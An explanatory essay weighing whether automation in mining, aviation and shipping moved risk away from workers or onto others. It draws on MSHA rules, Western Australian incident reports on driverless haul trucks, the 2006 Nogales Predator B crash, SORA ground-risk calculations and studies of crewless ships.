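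Training and warnings had not stopped the deaths, so in 2015 MSHA required mines to fit most continuous mining machines with proximity detection. With the systems approved at the time, each miner at the face wears a device that the machine can sense. The machine gives a warning as a miner gets close and must stop before touching the miner. It can't detect a miner who isn't wearing the device. About half of the 863 machines in use already had such a system, and MSHA gave mines until March 2018 to fit the rest.

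MSHA projected that the rule would prevent nine deaths and 49 injuries over ten years. It estimated the cost at $4.7 million a year and the benefits at $6.0 million to $6.5 million. These forecasts are based on past accidents and don't measure what the rule achieved, but they suggest that a fairly cheap device could remove much of a danger that had persisted for decades after mines adopted remote control.

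These figures don't show whether remote control saved lives overall. MSHA counted the people the machines crushed, and the Bureau of Mines counted those who died under falling roof, but neither counted the operators who would have died at the face if they had stayed on board. Working farther from the face may also have spared some operators from lung disease, since the machines throw up coal dust, and accident reports would not record that benefit. To estimate the net effect, researchers would need rates of death and illness per hour worked for crews with and without operators on board, in mines with similar roofs.

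### Driverless trucks at Jimblebar

Haul truck drivers still die in American mines. In October 2025, a miner died when his haul truck went over the bank of earth at the edge of the road and into a flooded pit, according to MSHA's *October 28, 2025 Fatality* (2025). MSHA's *Fatality Alert* (2026) records another death in July 2026, the 16th in US mining that year, when a miner's truck hit a second haul truck. Both trucks had drivers, so these are the kind of deaths that automation prevents.

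Driverless fleets have grown quickly. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) puts the worldwide total in 2022 at 1,070 trucks, two-thirds of them in Australia. By July 2026, a single Chinese company, CiDi, had more than 1,700 autonomous vehicles in about 30 quarries and coal mines, according to *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (Nordqvist, 2026).

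BHP introduced driverless trucks at Jimblebar, its iron ore mine in Western Australia. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) reports that the rate of haul-truck incidents there fell by more than 90 per cent over four years that included the change. The rate covers trucks with and without drivers. The analysis doesn't include a similar mine that kept its drivers, so it can't separate the effect of automation from that of other changes at the site.

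Burgess-Limerick and colleagues took the figure from Pascoe, McGough and Jansz's *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (2022), a study of 998 incidents recorded since the mine opened in 2013. Pascoe and colleagues also compared the two kinds of truck directly and found a much smaller gap. From the 2014 to the 2018 financial year, trucks with drivers averaged 968 incidents per million hours of driving and driverless trucks averaged 866, about 11 per cent fewer.

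Both figures can be correct. If the rate for the whole mine fell by 90 per cent while the two averages stayed so close, the rate for at least one kind of truck must have changed a great deal. Driverless trucks may have had many incidents at first and far fewer once staff had learned to run them. Or better roads and stricter traffic rules may have made all the trucks safer. Automation would explain most of the improvement in the first case, though only after a difficult start, and much less of it in the second.

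At these rates a truck had an incident about once every thousand hours, so most incidents must have been minor. A large fall in minor incidents is good news, but it is weak evidence that deaths fell too. Pascoe and colleagues also found that the causes had changed. The most common hazard with human drivers was their lack of awareness, while with driverless trucks it was the condition of the road, including objects that a truck did or did not recognise. They concluded that automation had transformed the mine's risks rather than eliminated them.

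The mining company Rio Tinto has reported a similar benefit, with roughly a tenth as many near-collisions at its driverless sites as at sites with drivers. This is the company's own comparison, and the mines may also differ in layout, traffic and age.

### What goes wrong with driverless trucks

Western Australia's mining regulator publishes short summaries of incidents to warn the industry. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 summaries involving driverless haul trucks between January 2010 and May 2021.

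| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| A vehicle with a driver entered the truck's path | 18, including 7 collisions |
| The truck lost traction on a wet road | 10 |
| A mechanical or electrical part failed | 10 |
| Other | 15 |

The summaries are useful for learning how accidents happen, but they can't be used to calculate an accident rate because they don't record how many hours the trucks worked or how many incidents went unpublished.

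In some of these incidents, automation protected people. In March 2019, an empty truck at Jimblebar slid into the path of a loaded one during a storm. The trucks collided, but nobody was in either one. The trade magazine Fully Loaded also reported the accident. On another occasion, lightning struck a driverless truck and made a tyre explode, but nobody was in the cab.

In 2017 a driverless truck was going down a curved ramp at 47 kilometres an hour when its rear wheels lost their grip, apparently because someone had put too much water on the road to keep the dust down. The truck braked, left its planned path, braked harder, and slid into the bank. Engineers found that it had operated as designed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think an alert, experienced driver might have noticed the wet surface and slowed down, but they say nobody knows whether driverless trucks lose traction more often than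 others.

The 18 encounters with other vehicles matter more for human safety, because each of those vehicles had a driver. Water carts, graders and light vehicles share the roads with driverless trucks, and their drivers have a screen that shows each truck's planned path. One driver misread the screen at night. Another lost track of the road while looking at the screen, which was between the front seats. In 2018 the driver of a light vehicle went through an intersection less than 10 metres from a truck that had braked for it, and neither stopped nor reported the incident. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver had come to rely on the trucks to stop, and they point out that the same behaviour on a wet road could easily kill someone.

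A collision at Jimblebar in August 2014 shows how the encounter can go wrong even when a driver is trying to avoid it. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* gives the regulator's account:

1. During a night shift, a control-room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator.
2. The intersection and the loop existed in the control system, but nobody had put up signs or marked them on the ground.
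3. A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen for following the truck, but did not fully understand where it was going.
4. The truck turned across the water cart's path at about 40 kilometres an hour.
5. The driver saw the danger and tried to steer clear, while the truck detected the water cart too late to stop.
6. They collided, damaging the truck badly and leaving the water-cart driver with minor injuries.

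The regulator blamed the mine's procedures for planning and assigning roads, and the driver's limited awareness of the truck's path. A change to the map had altered the traffic on a road, and the person on that road did not know. The injured person had never driven the haul truck, so in Graham and Wiener's scheme this is a risk transfer.

### Recovery work

A driverless truck that stops unexpectedly can block a road, so someone may have to board it and drive it away. On 29 December 2019 two workers in Western Australia were doing this when both of their trucks began to move. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* sets out the sequence:

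1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two driverless trucks stopped.
2. The mine sent two operators to recover them by hand. People on site believed that the trucks had lost contact with the network and could not restart by themselves.
3. In fact the trucks were still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact, and the system was keeping a safety zone around those vehicles.
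4. On instructions, staff began to deactivate the nearby vehicles in the control system.
5. When they deactivated the last one, its safety zone disappeared. Nothing now held the trucks, which returned to their previous orders.
6. The trucks sounded their horns twice and drove forward while the operators were boarding.
7. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other jumped clear as the second truck drove past.

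The trucks had been in "exception" mode, a temporary stop, rather than "suspended" mode, in which people may approach. Lights on the outside of the trucks showed the difference, but the operators did not notice them. The regulator suggested that earlier network faults might have made the operators less wary. The trucks did not detect that people were about to climb aboard.

The first failure, in the wireless trailer, had correctly made the trucks stop. No single part of the system had malfunctioned when they later moved off. The danger arose during the recovery, because people acted on a mistaken idea of why the trucks were standing still. Someone walking towards a truck needs to know that it can't move, and seeing it stand still is only weak evidence of that.

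Other accidents have followed a similar pattern. In October 2018 a worker boarded a truck that had stopped on a ramp and drove it uphill, into the path of an overtaking driverless truck. The system had not yet begun to broadcast the restarted truck's position, and the driver had no indication of this in the cab. At a Queensland coal mine, an excavator operator got out during a communications breakdown and was on the way back to the cab when the connection returned. A driverless truck hit the excavator before the operator could move the boom, as Mining Monthly's *Autonomous truck hits excavator at Qld mine* reports.

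Recovering a stopped truck may not always require someone to board it. Pitts, a writer for the trade publication Skillings, reports that 100 driverless trucks at the Huaneng Yimin coal mine in China have no cab. Nobody can climb in and drive one away, so the mine must move it remotely or send people and equipment to tow or repair it. The safety of recovery there depends on how often the mine uses each method.

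### A simulation and a dispute

Since real accidents are too few to compare fleets reliably, some researchers simulate them. *A Simulation-Based Risk Assessment Model for Comparative Analysis of Collisions* (Goli, Moniri-Morad and colleagues, 2025) modelled an open-pit mine in Nevada with human-driven, mixed and driverless truck fleets. The simulated driverless fleet had about 91.7 per cent fewer collisions than the human-driven one.

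That result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Goli and colleagues started from an old estimate that human error causes 85 per cent of truck accidents. They assumed that driverless trucks would have an accident rate 85 per cent lower in the mixed fleet, where they made up a fifth of the trucks, and 99 per cent lower in the fully driverless fleet. The simulation calculated how often trucks would collide at intersections, but it could not test whether automation prevents 99 per cent of accidents, because that figure was an input.

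The model also counts only collisions between haul trucks, which in a fully driverless fleet are the collisions least likely to hurt anyone, since both cabs are empty. It leaves out recovery work and encounters with water carts and light vehicles, which are the most common type in the Western Australian summaries. The simulation may help a mine find its busiest intersections, but it is weak evidence about deaths.

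In August 2025, the workers' union at Escondida in Chile, the world's largest copper mine, disagreed with BHP, their employer, about how many people remained exposed to danger. BHP had recently finished automating 33 trucks and eight drills in one part of the site. The union said that one driverless truck had hit a mechanical shovel and another had overturned. It mentioned no injuries but called the trucks a "huge risk", according to Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues in *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*. BHP replied that one of the incidents had happened in March and that nobody had been exposed in the collision with the shovel, which it was still investigating. It said it had "totally eliminated" people's exposure while material moves in the open pit.

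The union has often criticised BHP and has gone on strike during contract talks, so it has reasons to stress the danger, just as BHP has reasons to play it down. But the union's leader, Patricio Tapia, also pointed out that although workers no longer drive the trucks, they do other jobs in the area, such as maintaining the roads. Even if BHP is right that nobody was exposed in the collision with the shovel, people could still sometimes be near the trucks, as Tapia says. Records of who enters the area, how often and for how long would show how much exposure remains.

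On 24 July 2026, a large truck reversed over a light vehicle at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland, killing one worker and badly injuring another. Xinhua's *1 worker dead, 1 seriously injured after vehicle crushed* (2026) doesn't mention whether the truck had a driver, so the death can't yet be counted as evidence for or against driverless trucks.

### The net effect

Driverless trucks have probably made haulage safer overall. They remove many drivers from a job that still kills people, and collisions between two empty trucks injure nobody. Haight and Burgess-Limerick, who visited mines in four countries, expect automation to improve safety on the whole. Most people in the incidents they describe escaped unhurt, although several escapes depended on luck or quick reactions. The size of the improvement is much less certain. The claim of 90 per cent is based on incidents at one mine, and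 the direct comparison there found a difference of only about 11 per cent. Neither figure measures deaths per hour worked among everyone on site.

It is uncertain whether remote-controlled coal cutters made mining safer or more dangerous overall. Operators could stand farther from the face but lost the protection of the machine's canopy, and deeper cuts exposed the whole crew to more unsupported roof. Proximity detection reduces the risk of being crushed by the machine but does not prevent roof falls.

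The remaining risk falls on different people in the two cases. Beside a coal cutter, it falls mainly on the operator and a small crew, who do much the same job as before from a different place. In an open pit, the drivers have gone, some of them to control rooms where the workload is heavy but no truck can reach them. The people still in danger drive water carts, graders and light vehicles, operate excavators, maintain the roads and recover stopped trucks. Pascoe (2023) found that automation also left people to clear objects that the trucks had detected and to call trucks in to be loaded. Many of these workers were at risk from haul trucks before automation too, but now there is no driver in the truck who might see them, and their safety depends on a map, a screen and a correct understanding of why a truck has stopped.

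## What happened in aviation when pilots left the aircraft?

An aircraft that loses power has to come down, unlike a driverless truck, which usually stops where it breaks down. A remote pilot can't always choose where the aircraft lands. If nobody is aboard, the crash can't kill a pilot, but it can still kill people below or in another aircraft. This transfers risk from a pilot who accepted it as part of the job to people who never agreed to it.

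### Losses of military drones

The US Air Force has flown large drones since the 1990s, and at first it lost many of them. In the five years to September 2005, it lost 14.2 Predator surveillance drones per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 3.0 for the U-2, a piloted spy plane.

The record then improved quickly. Cowsert (2012), in *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement*, reports that the Air Force's large drones had 13 serious accidents in the 2011 fiscal year, or 3.83 per 100,000 hours. Air Force analysts attributed the improvement to better pilot training and airframe changes. By then the Predator's accident rate was approaching that of the F-16, a crewed fighter. Two newer drones, the Reaper and the Global Hawk, had lower rates than the F-16, and Cowsert notes that both have back-up systems like those of crewed aircraft.

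The Air Force also raised the damage threshold for a serious accident from $1 million to $2 million around 2010. That can't explain the improvement, because a destroyed aircraft counted under either definition. The F-16 is a questionable comparison, though, because fighter pilots practise combat manoeuvres at high speed, while a Predator spends most of its time circling. So a drone with the same accident rate may still be the less reliable machine.

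The U.S. Air Force's *RPAs meet mission goals safe and on time* makes a weaker comparison, between 3.23 drone losses per 100,000 hours and more than 12 accidents in general aviation, which is mostly private and light aircraft. Marshall, an Air Force safety specialist, concludes, "I would rather have our RPAs [drones] flying over my house than general aviation." But the drone figure counts only aircraft lost, while the general aviation figure also includes accidents after which the aircraft could be repaired. Military drones also do much of their flying over deserts and war zones, where there are few houses.

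A drone can crash more often than a crewed aircraft and still kill fewer people. Suppose, using an invented figure, that half of all U-2 losses killed the pilot. At 3.0 losses per 100,000 hours, that would be 1.5 deaths. The early Predator would have killed as many people over the same hours only if more than one in ten of its crashes had caused a death on the ground. Most crashes over empty country kill nobody, so the Predator was probably safer for people even when it was much worse for the Air Force's budget.

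Recent accident rates are harder to find. The public figures for Reaper accidents stop at 2021, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025). Losses in war are better known. Scanlon's *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles* (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service counted 81 US aircraft lost or damaged in the 2026 war with Iran. Army Recognition's *U.S. Military Records 81 Aircraft Lost or Damaged in Iran War* (2026) reports that 45 of them were Reapers. These counts give no loss rate without flying hours. They may also reflect how commanders use drones, since an officer may send a Reaper where he would not send a crew.

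### The crash near Nogales

On the night of 25 April 2006, a Predator B, the model the Air Force calls the Reaper, was patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). It had a 20-metre wingspan and could weigh 4.5 tonnes. The pilot worked for the manufacturer, General Atomics, and sat in a control station at an airfield in Arizona. The station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for a Border Patrol agent who ran the camera. *Brief of Accident* (2007), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the accident that followed.

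Each console had a lever whose function depended on whether the console was being used to fly the aircraft or operate the camera. On the console used to fly the aircraft, pushing the lever forward opened the fuel valve, and moving it to the middle closed the valve and stopped the engine. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the lens opening, and the middle position locked the setting. The agent normally left it there. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could fly from the camera console, and its levers would then control the aircraft. A checklist told the pilot to match the lever positions on the two consoles before switching.

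1. Shortly after the pilot took over at 3 a.m., his screens froze.
2. He decided to move to the camera console. He was in a hurry and did not use the checklist.
3. At 3:32:57 he switched control. The lever was in the middle, so the fuel valve closed and the engine stopped.
4. Four seconds later an engine warning appeared on a lower screen.
5. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. He thought that the second console had frozen too.
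6. He and a technician cut the radio link on purpose, because a Predator B without a link was meant to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set route until someone restored contact.
7. Without an engine it could not climb. It sank below the line of sight of the ground antenna, and nobody could reach it again.
8. At about 3:50 it hit a hillside, less than 100 yards from a house. Nobody was hurt.

According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to CBP, the second console was working, and the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the fault. But the main display on the camera console did not show engine data, because camera operators did not need it. The lower screen mixed the engine warning with several others without ranking them by urgency. An alarm sounded, but it used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought it meant that the satellite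 link had failed. A pilot on board would probably have heard the engine stop and felt the aircraft slow down.

The stopped engine also disabled several safeguards, which makes this a small common-cause failure. To save its battery, the aircraft switched off its satellite link, which was the back-up for the radio, and its transponder, which sends air traffic controllers the aircraft's identity and height. The automatic ignition system also stopped working because it needed the satellite link.

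Controllers therefore lost track of an aircraft that was gliding into airspace open to other traffic. They kept other aircraft out of the airspace below it and waited for it to fly home, as drones had done after earlier lost links. CBP had changed the emergency route without telling the controllers. The contractor that drew up the route had used a satellite-image website whose images were up to three years old. Neither the contractor nor CBP checked by any other means whether people lived under the route.

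A log had recorded 16 console freezes since December, and the fault occurred twice before take-off that evening. Technicians swapped circuit cards between the consoles and launched the aircraft anyway. In 2004 a US Coast Guard crew had stopped the engine of a very similar drone in the same way, but restarted it. The pilot at Nogales had flown the Predator B for only 27 hours, and the model he flew before had no such lever to match. CBP had approved him to fly only with an instructor in the room, but the instructor was in a hangar across the airfield.

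The NTSB gave the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the instructor's absence as the probable cause, and listed the frozen consoles, poor maintenance and weak supervision by CBP as contributing factors. It also asked for design changes so that nobody could stop the engine by accident.

Afterwards, the control centre in Albuquerque did not file an accident report. Its manager explained that he did not consider the crash an accident because nobody had boarded the aircraft. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows that he had some basis for this view. International rules, and the NTSB's own, defined an aircraft accident as an event that occurs between the first person boarding and the last person leaving. As drones replaced crewed aircraft, an analyst using that definition could have seen accidents fall even if just as many aircraft were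 crashing.

### Calculating the risk on the ground

Regulators can estimate the danger to people below before a drone has crashed on anyone. They multiply five factors:

*R* = *f* × *A* × *D* × *s* × *k*

Here *R* is the expected number of deaths on the ground per flight hour, *f* is the drone's crash rate per flight hour, *A* is the area it strikes, *D* is the number of people per unit of area, *s* is the share of them without shelter, and *k* is the chance that a person it strikes will die. The example values are invented, although the crash rate is close to that of the early Predator.

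| Factor | Invented value |
|---|---|
| *f*, crashes per flight hour | 1 in 10,000 |
| *A*, area struck | 100 m², or 0.0001 km² |
| *D*, people per km² | 400 |
| *s*, share without shelter | 0.1 |
| *k*, chance of death if struck | 0.5 |

The result is 0.0000002 deaths per flight hour, or one death in five million hours. If the same drone flies over a town with 4,000 people per square kilometre, the figure rises to one in 500,000 hours. If everyone in the town is outdoors for a festival, it rises to one in 50,000.

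Of the five factors, the crash rate is usually the hardest to establish for a new drone. A manufacturer would need about 30,000 hours of flight without a crash to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one crash per 10,000 hours. Population maps are easy to obtain, but they show where people live, not where they are during the day.

Most operators don't have to do this sum themselves, because they can use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators. The European Union adopted the current version, 2.5, in 2025. *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sets the target at fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, counting only people who have no part in the operation. By this standard, the invented drone could fly over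 the countryside but not over the town, unless its operator at least halved the crash rate or found some other way to reduce the danger.

SORA replaces the multiplication with a table of ground risk classes, which CAA Norway's *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class* reproduces. These are the starting classes for three sizes of drone, each with its own speed limit:

| People per km² | 1 m, up to 25 m/s | 3 m, up to 35 m/s | 20 m, up to 120 m/s |
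|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Fewer than 50 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Fewer than 500 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Fewer than 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Fewer than 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Ten times as many people adds one class, so the scale is logarithmic. *SORA risk assessment*, from the Finnish regulator Traficom, explains that an operator can also generally subtract one point for a measure that reduces the risk by about 90 per cent. A small drone that could not break through a house roof gets a one-point reduction for shelter, except over large open-air crowds. If the final class is above 7, SORA no longer applies and the drone needs certification. An aircraft as large as the Predator B would start at class 8 or higher over a town.

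The operator then combines the ground class with a similar class for the risk of collision in the air. Under JARUS's *SORA v2.5 Main Body* (2024), the two classes determine which of six assurance levels applies, each with its own safety objectives. The more people a crash could kill, the more evidence the operator must give that the drone will stay under control.

SORA combines *A* and *k* into a "critical area", within which a crash would be expected to kill anyone present. EASA explains that the standard model assumes a fixed-wing drone, which comes in at a shallow angle and sweeps a long strip of ground. The model therefore overestimates the danger from a drone that drops almost straight down, and EASA has published a separate calculation for steep impacts.

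The target limits deaths per hour flown, so total deaths can rise as drones fly more. If drones flew five million hours a year at exactly the permitted risk, they would kill five people a year, and ten if the flying doubled. The average also hides differences in risk between people on the ground. A family living below a busy delivery route would bear much more of the risk than one a few streets away, even if both received the same number of parcels.

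EASA chose the target so that drones would endanger people on the ground no more than crewed aircraft do. Operators therefore get no credit for keeping crew out of danger. Drones that killed two people on the ground per million hours would miss the target, even if they replaced helicopters that killed twenty crew members over the same number of hours. A positive risk balance would favour the drones because fewer people would die overall, but SORA gives priority to people on the ground.

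### Drones in place of helicopters and light aircraft

Power companies, farmers and surveyors now use drones for work that crews used to do from helicopters and light aircraft. Much of this work is dangerous because crews fly low, near wires and trees, with little time to recover from a mistake. A rough estimate suggests that replacing these crews with drones saves lives, but several of its inputs are guesses.

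The US Air Force puts the accident rate for general aviation at 12 per 100,000 hours, or 120 per million. If one accident in six kills a crew of two, there would be 40 crew deaths per million hours. If a drone needs five hours to do what a helicopter does in one, replacing those million hours would take five million drone hours. Drones that only just met SORA's target would kill five people on the ground in that time, for a net saving of 35 lives. The saving would disappear only if each crewed hour took 40 drone hours to replace.

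Some large errors in the estimate would not erase the margin. The estimate leaves out people the crewed aircraft would have killed on the ground, which makes the drone look slightly worse than it should. But SORA's target is a standard for approving flights, not a record of how drones perform. The estimate also omits the risks to the drone team, who may have to drive along a power line that a helicopter crew would have flown over. A road accident on the way is as much a harm of the inspection as a crash.

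The balance should also differ between jobs. A drone spraying an empty field can hit almost nobody except its own team, who stand nearby to refill the tank and change batteries, while a drone inspecting a power line through a suburb passes over people all day. To replace the guesses, researchers would need data on deaths per kilometre of line inspected or per hectare sprayed, counting the crew, the ground team and the public, for both crewed aircraft and drones.

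Drones also add a risk of collision, which is greatest while drones and crewed aircraft do the same work. In February 2020, a helicopter and a small drone collided while both were filming an off-road race at Johnson Valley in California. The NTSB reports that the drone's pilot knew helicopters were operating nearby. The helicopter had only minor damage, and the two people in it were unhurt. If the drone had replaced the helicopter, nobody in the air would have been at risk. Mines had the same problem when crewed and uncrewed vehicles worked together.

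### Flying beyond visual sight

As Cowsert explains, the FAA requires anyone operating an aircraft to "see and avoid" others, which a drone pilot in a control room can't do. In 2012 the Air Force needed special permission to fly its drones through ordinary American airspace. It was preparing a safety case for a system at Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico that would use ground-based radar in place of the pilot's eyes.

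Regulators first dealt with the problem for small civil drones by requiring pilots to keep them in sight. That rule limits the collision risk but also much of the benefit, because a drone that must stay near its pilot is a poor substitute for a helicopter for work along a long power line. American companies that wanted to fly farther had to apply for a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, known as Part 108, to make such flights routine. Under the proposal, drones would give way to aircraft that broadcast their position but would often have priority over those that do not.

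This would change who has to prevent a collision. The pilot of an old crop sprayer without a transmitter could previously expect a drone's operator to keep clear. Under the proposal, that pilot would have to either buy equipment or try to spot a small drone from a moving cockpit. A cheap transmitter could make both aircraft safer, which Graham and Wiener would call a risk-superior change, but the pilot would have to pay for it despite gaining nothing from the drone.

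In Europe, an operator can use SORA to apply for permission to fly beyond visual line of sight. The 2025 update replaced descriptions of population density with numbers, as EASA notes, so two operators planning the same route are more likely to arrive at the same class.

### Airliners with fewer pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have also proposed removing one of the two pilots from airliners, at least for part of the flight. EASA began studying the idea in 2021 and considered two versions. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies the cruise while the other sleeps, and both are at the controls for take-off and landing. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies the entire flight alone.

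Neither version does much to keep people out of danger. In the first, the sleeping pilot is still on the aircraft. In the second, one pilot stays home while perhaps 180 passengers fly with half the usual crew. The second pilot is therefore almost entirely a safeguard, and removing them can be justified only by efficiency or by automation that does their job better.

Suppose that a pilot flying alone becomes suddenly ill and incapacitated once in every million flight hours, and that automation and controllers on the ground save nine out of ten of those flights (both figures are invented). If each flight carries 180 people and everyone on the tenth dies, the average would be 18 deaths per million flight hours. With two pilots, the other one takes over, and the flight is in serious trouble only if something disables both, such as a loss of cabin pressure.

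EASA could not show that the reduced crews were safe enough. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the unresolved risks as incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking, in which each pilot looks for the other's mistakes. These risks can combine. A pilot flying at night while the other sleeps has nobody to talk to and may doze off without anyone noticing. If an alarm then sounds, one person has to fly the aircraft, find the fault and talk to controllers, at least until the other pilot has woken up and understood the problem.

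EASA's report concluded that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, as quoted in AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). This conclusion is about the evidence and does not predict a number of extra deaths, and a better cockpit might change it. But EASA required those who wanted to remove a pilot to show that their proposal was as safe as a crew of two in a modern airliner, which is a demanding baseline.

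EASA paused its work on new rules, and pilots' unions welcomed the decision. Both the unions and manufacturers have a stake in the rules, the unions through jobs and the manufacturers through aircraft sales. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that before EASA returns to the question, it wants cockpits that can manage a lone pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats. A second pilot already does part of each of these tasks.

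## What would happen at sea if ships sailed without crews?

A cargo ship can be several days from port, so its crew also have to make repairs and fight fires. Sometimes they are the only people close enough to help another vessel. Removing them would protect them from fire, storms and shipwreck, but the ship and everyone near it would lose their help.

Researchers can still mostly only forecast whether crewless ships would make the sea safer. In 2021, the shipping magazine Hansa noted that nobody could directly compare crewed and crewless cargo ships, because no large crewless ones were in operation. There were still few in May 2026, although owners were testing more, according to PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances*. Researchers have therefore studied accidents on ordinary ships and tried to work out what would have happened without a crew.

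### A hundred accidents without a crew

*Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels on maritime transportation* (Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala, 2017) re-examined 100 official accident reports. The accidents involved 119 vessels, killed 63 people and injured 28. Most happened in coastal waters or on the open sea, where a ship might one day sail without a crew. The researchers imagined a ship that steers itself and calls an operator on shore when it meets something it can't handle. They asked whether each accident would have been more or less likely on such a ship, and its outcome better or worse.

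To judge likelihood, they sorted the causes into 21 categories and decided how each would affect a crewless ship. They expected mechanical faults to matter more, because nobody could adjust the equipment by hand, and poor planning to matter less, because both software and people on shore could check the route.

| Type of accident | Reports | Less likely without crew | More likely | No clear difference |
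|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 33 | 24 | 2 | 7 |
| Collision | 19 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Fire or explosion | 24 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Flooding | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Loss of stability, structure or buoyancy | 11 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Damage to cargo | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **100** | **47** | **16** | **37** |

Almost all of the improvement is in groundings and collisions, many of which happened because an officer was distracted or followed a bad plan. These two types made up 52 per cent of the sample but 73 per cent of accidents worldwide. Weighting the results to match the worldwide mix would raise the share of accidents that become less likely from 47 to about 60 per cent, and lower the share that become more likely from 16 to about 12 per cent.

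The improvement depends on the assumption that the control system would handle most conditions properly, which Wróbel and colleagues call "somewhat idealistic". Part of the result was therefore built into the analysis, as it was in the simulation of the Nevada mine. They also considered only about 30 per cent of their judgements to have low uncertainty.

### Fire and flooding on an empty ship

Removing the crew looked worse for the outcomes of accidents than for their likelihood. Without a crew, 16 of the 24 fires and six of the nine floodings would have done more damage. Crews had cooled the walls around a fire, fought flames where the ship's gas system was no use, and rerouted pipes to stop water coming in. Some found a leak that every sensor had missed. In one cargo accident, the crew could act in time only because they noticed a smell.

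A fire on the container ship Charlotte Maersk in 2010 shows how much work this can take. The ship was three hours out of Port Klang, Malaysia, when the crew saw smoke near the bow. A chemical had probably overheated in the sun and exploded, although its container was stowed under the rules of the time. The crew, other ships and a firefighting aircraft needed 24 hours to bring the fire under control. Crew members opened containers to put out small fires inside, and extra firefighters stayed aboard for the next 13 days. The fire destroyed about 160 containers, and one crew member had breathing problems from the smoke.

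Wróbel and colleagues judged that this fire would have been just as likely on a crewless ship and nearly impossible to put out remotely. But the extra damage would have been to the ship and cargo, and the injured crew member would have been safe on land. A fire can therefore count as worse in their study even if it hurts fewer people.

Their scoring also made worse outcomes easier to find than better ones. A single task that needed a person on the spot was enough to suggest that the outcome would have been worse without a crew. To suggest a better outcome, there had to be a death, a serious injury or a crew whose presence had got in the way. Crews did get in the way in five fires, when members died or were missing at a critical moment. This delayed the release of carbon dioxide, which puts out flames but can also suffocate people. On an empty ship, an operator could release the gas at once,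 as long as nobody had come aboard to make repairs.

### Lives saved because nobody is aboard

de Vos, Hekkenberg and Valdez Banda (2021), in *The Impact of Autonomous Ships on Safety at Sea*, counted deaths instead of judging individual accidents. They used a commercial database of 14,887 serious accidents to cargo, fishing and service ships between 2000 and 2018, in which 3,306 people died. They then calculated how many of those people would have lived if the ships had been empty, and how many if the crews had stayed but the ships had stopped running aground or hitting things.

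| Ships that change | Share of the fleet | Deaths prevented per year if nobody is aboard | Deaths prevented per year if crews stay but navigation is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo ships under 120 m | 23% | 83 (47%) | 22 (13%) |
| All cargo ships | 50% | 121 (70%) | 27 (16%) |
| All ships in the study | 100% | 174 (100%) | 36 (21%) |

Removing the crew would save far more lives than avoiding every navigation accident, because navigation accidents are common but cause only about a fifth of the deaths. Most people die when a ship takes in water and sinks. Small ships are the most dangerous, and 76 per cent of the deaths were on ships shorter than 120 metres. Few people die on container ships, so de Vos and colleagues see little safety reason to take crews off the largest ones.

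They assume that crewless ships would not have more accidents than crewed ones, because the public and regulators would not accept more. That is a prediction about regulation and doesn't show how the ships would perform. The assumption hardly matters for the crews, who would no longer be aboard, but it matters for people on other vessels. If all cargo ships had no crew, 53 deaths a year would remain, on fishing and service vessels. Those deaths would have to more than triple to cancel out the 121 lives saved.

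However, the study excludes passenger ships. One collision with a ferry would cancel out three years of lives saved if it killed about 360 people, so the average again doesn't show the risk of a rare disaster.

The database also leaves out workers who slip, fall overboard or have other accidents that don't damage the ship. In European figures for 2011 to 2018, such accidents accounted for 308 of 696 deaths. De Vos and colleagues conclude that their estimate of the benefit is too low, and they are probably right. But people would still have to moor and repair a crewless ship, and the European figures don't show how many of the 308 died doing such work.

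### Where human error would go

Published estimates of the share of accidents at sea caused by human error often range from 60 to 90 per cent. De Vos and colleagues found that few of these estimates came from original research, and they traced one popular source back to studies from the early 1990s. They also give a reason why automation might help less than the percentages suggest. Equipment failures that the crew fix usually go unreported, but the crew may be blamed in the report for a failure they can't fix.

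Suppose a fleet has 1,000 equipment faults a year and its crews deal with 990 of them (these figures are invented). Accident reports would cover only the other ten, and might attribute several of those to human error. An automated system that dealt with 980 faults, only about 1% fewer than the crews, would double the number of accidents.

Some of the missing evidence exists in ships' reports of near misses. According to Hansa, international safety rules require these reports when only a lucky break prevented a loss. But Wróbel and colleagues found no public data on accidents that crews had prevented.

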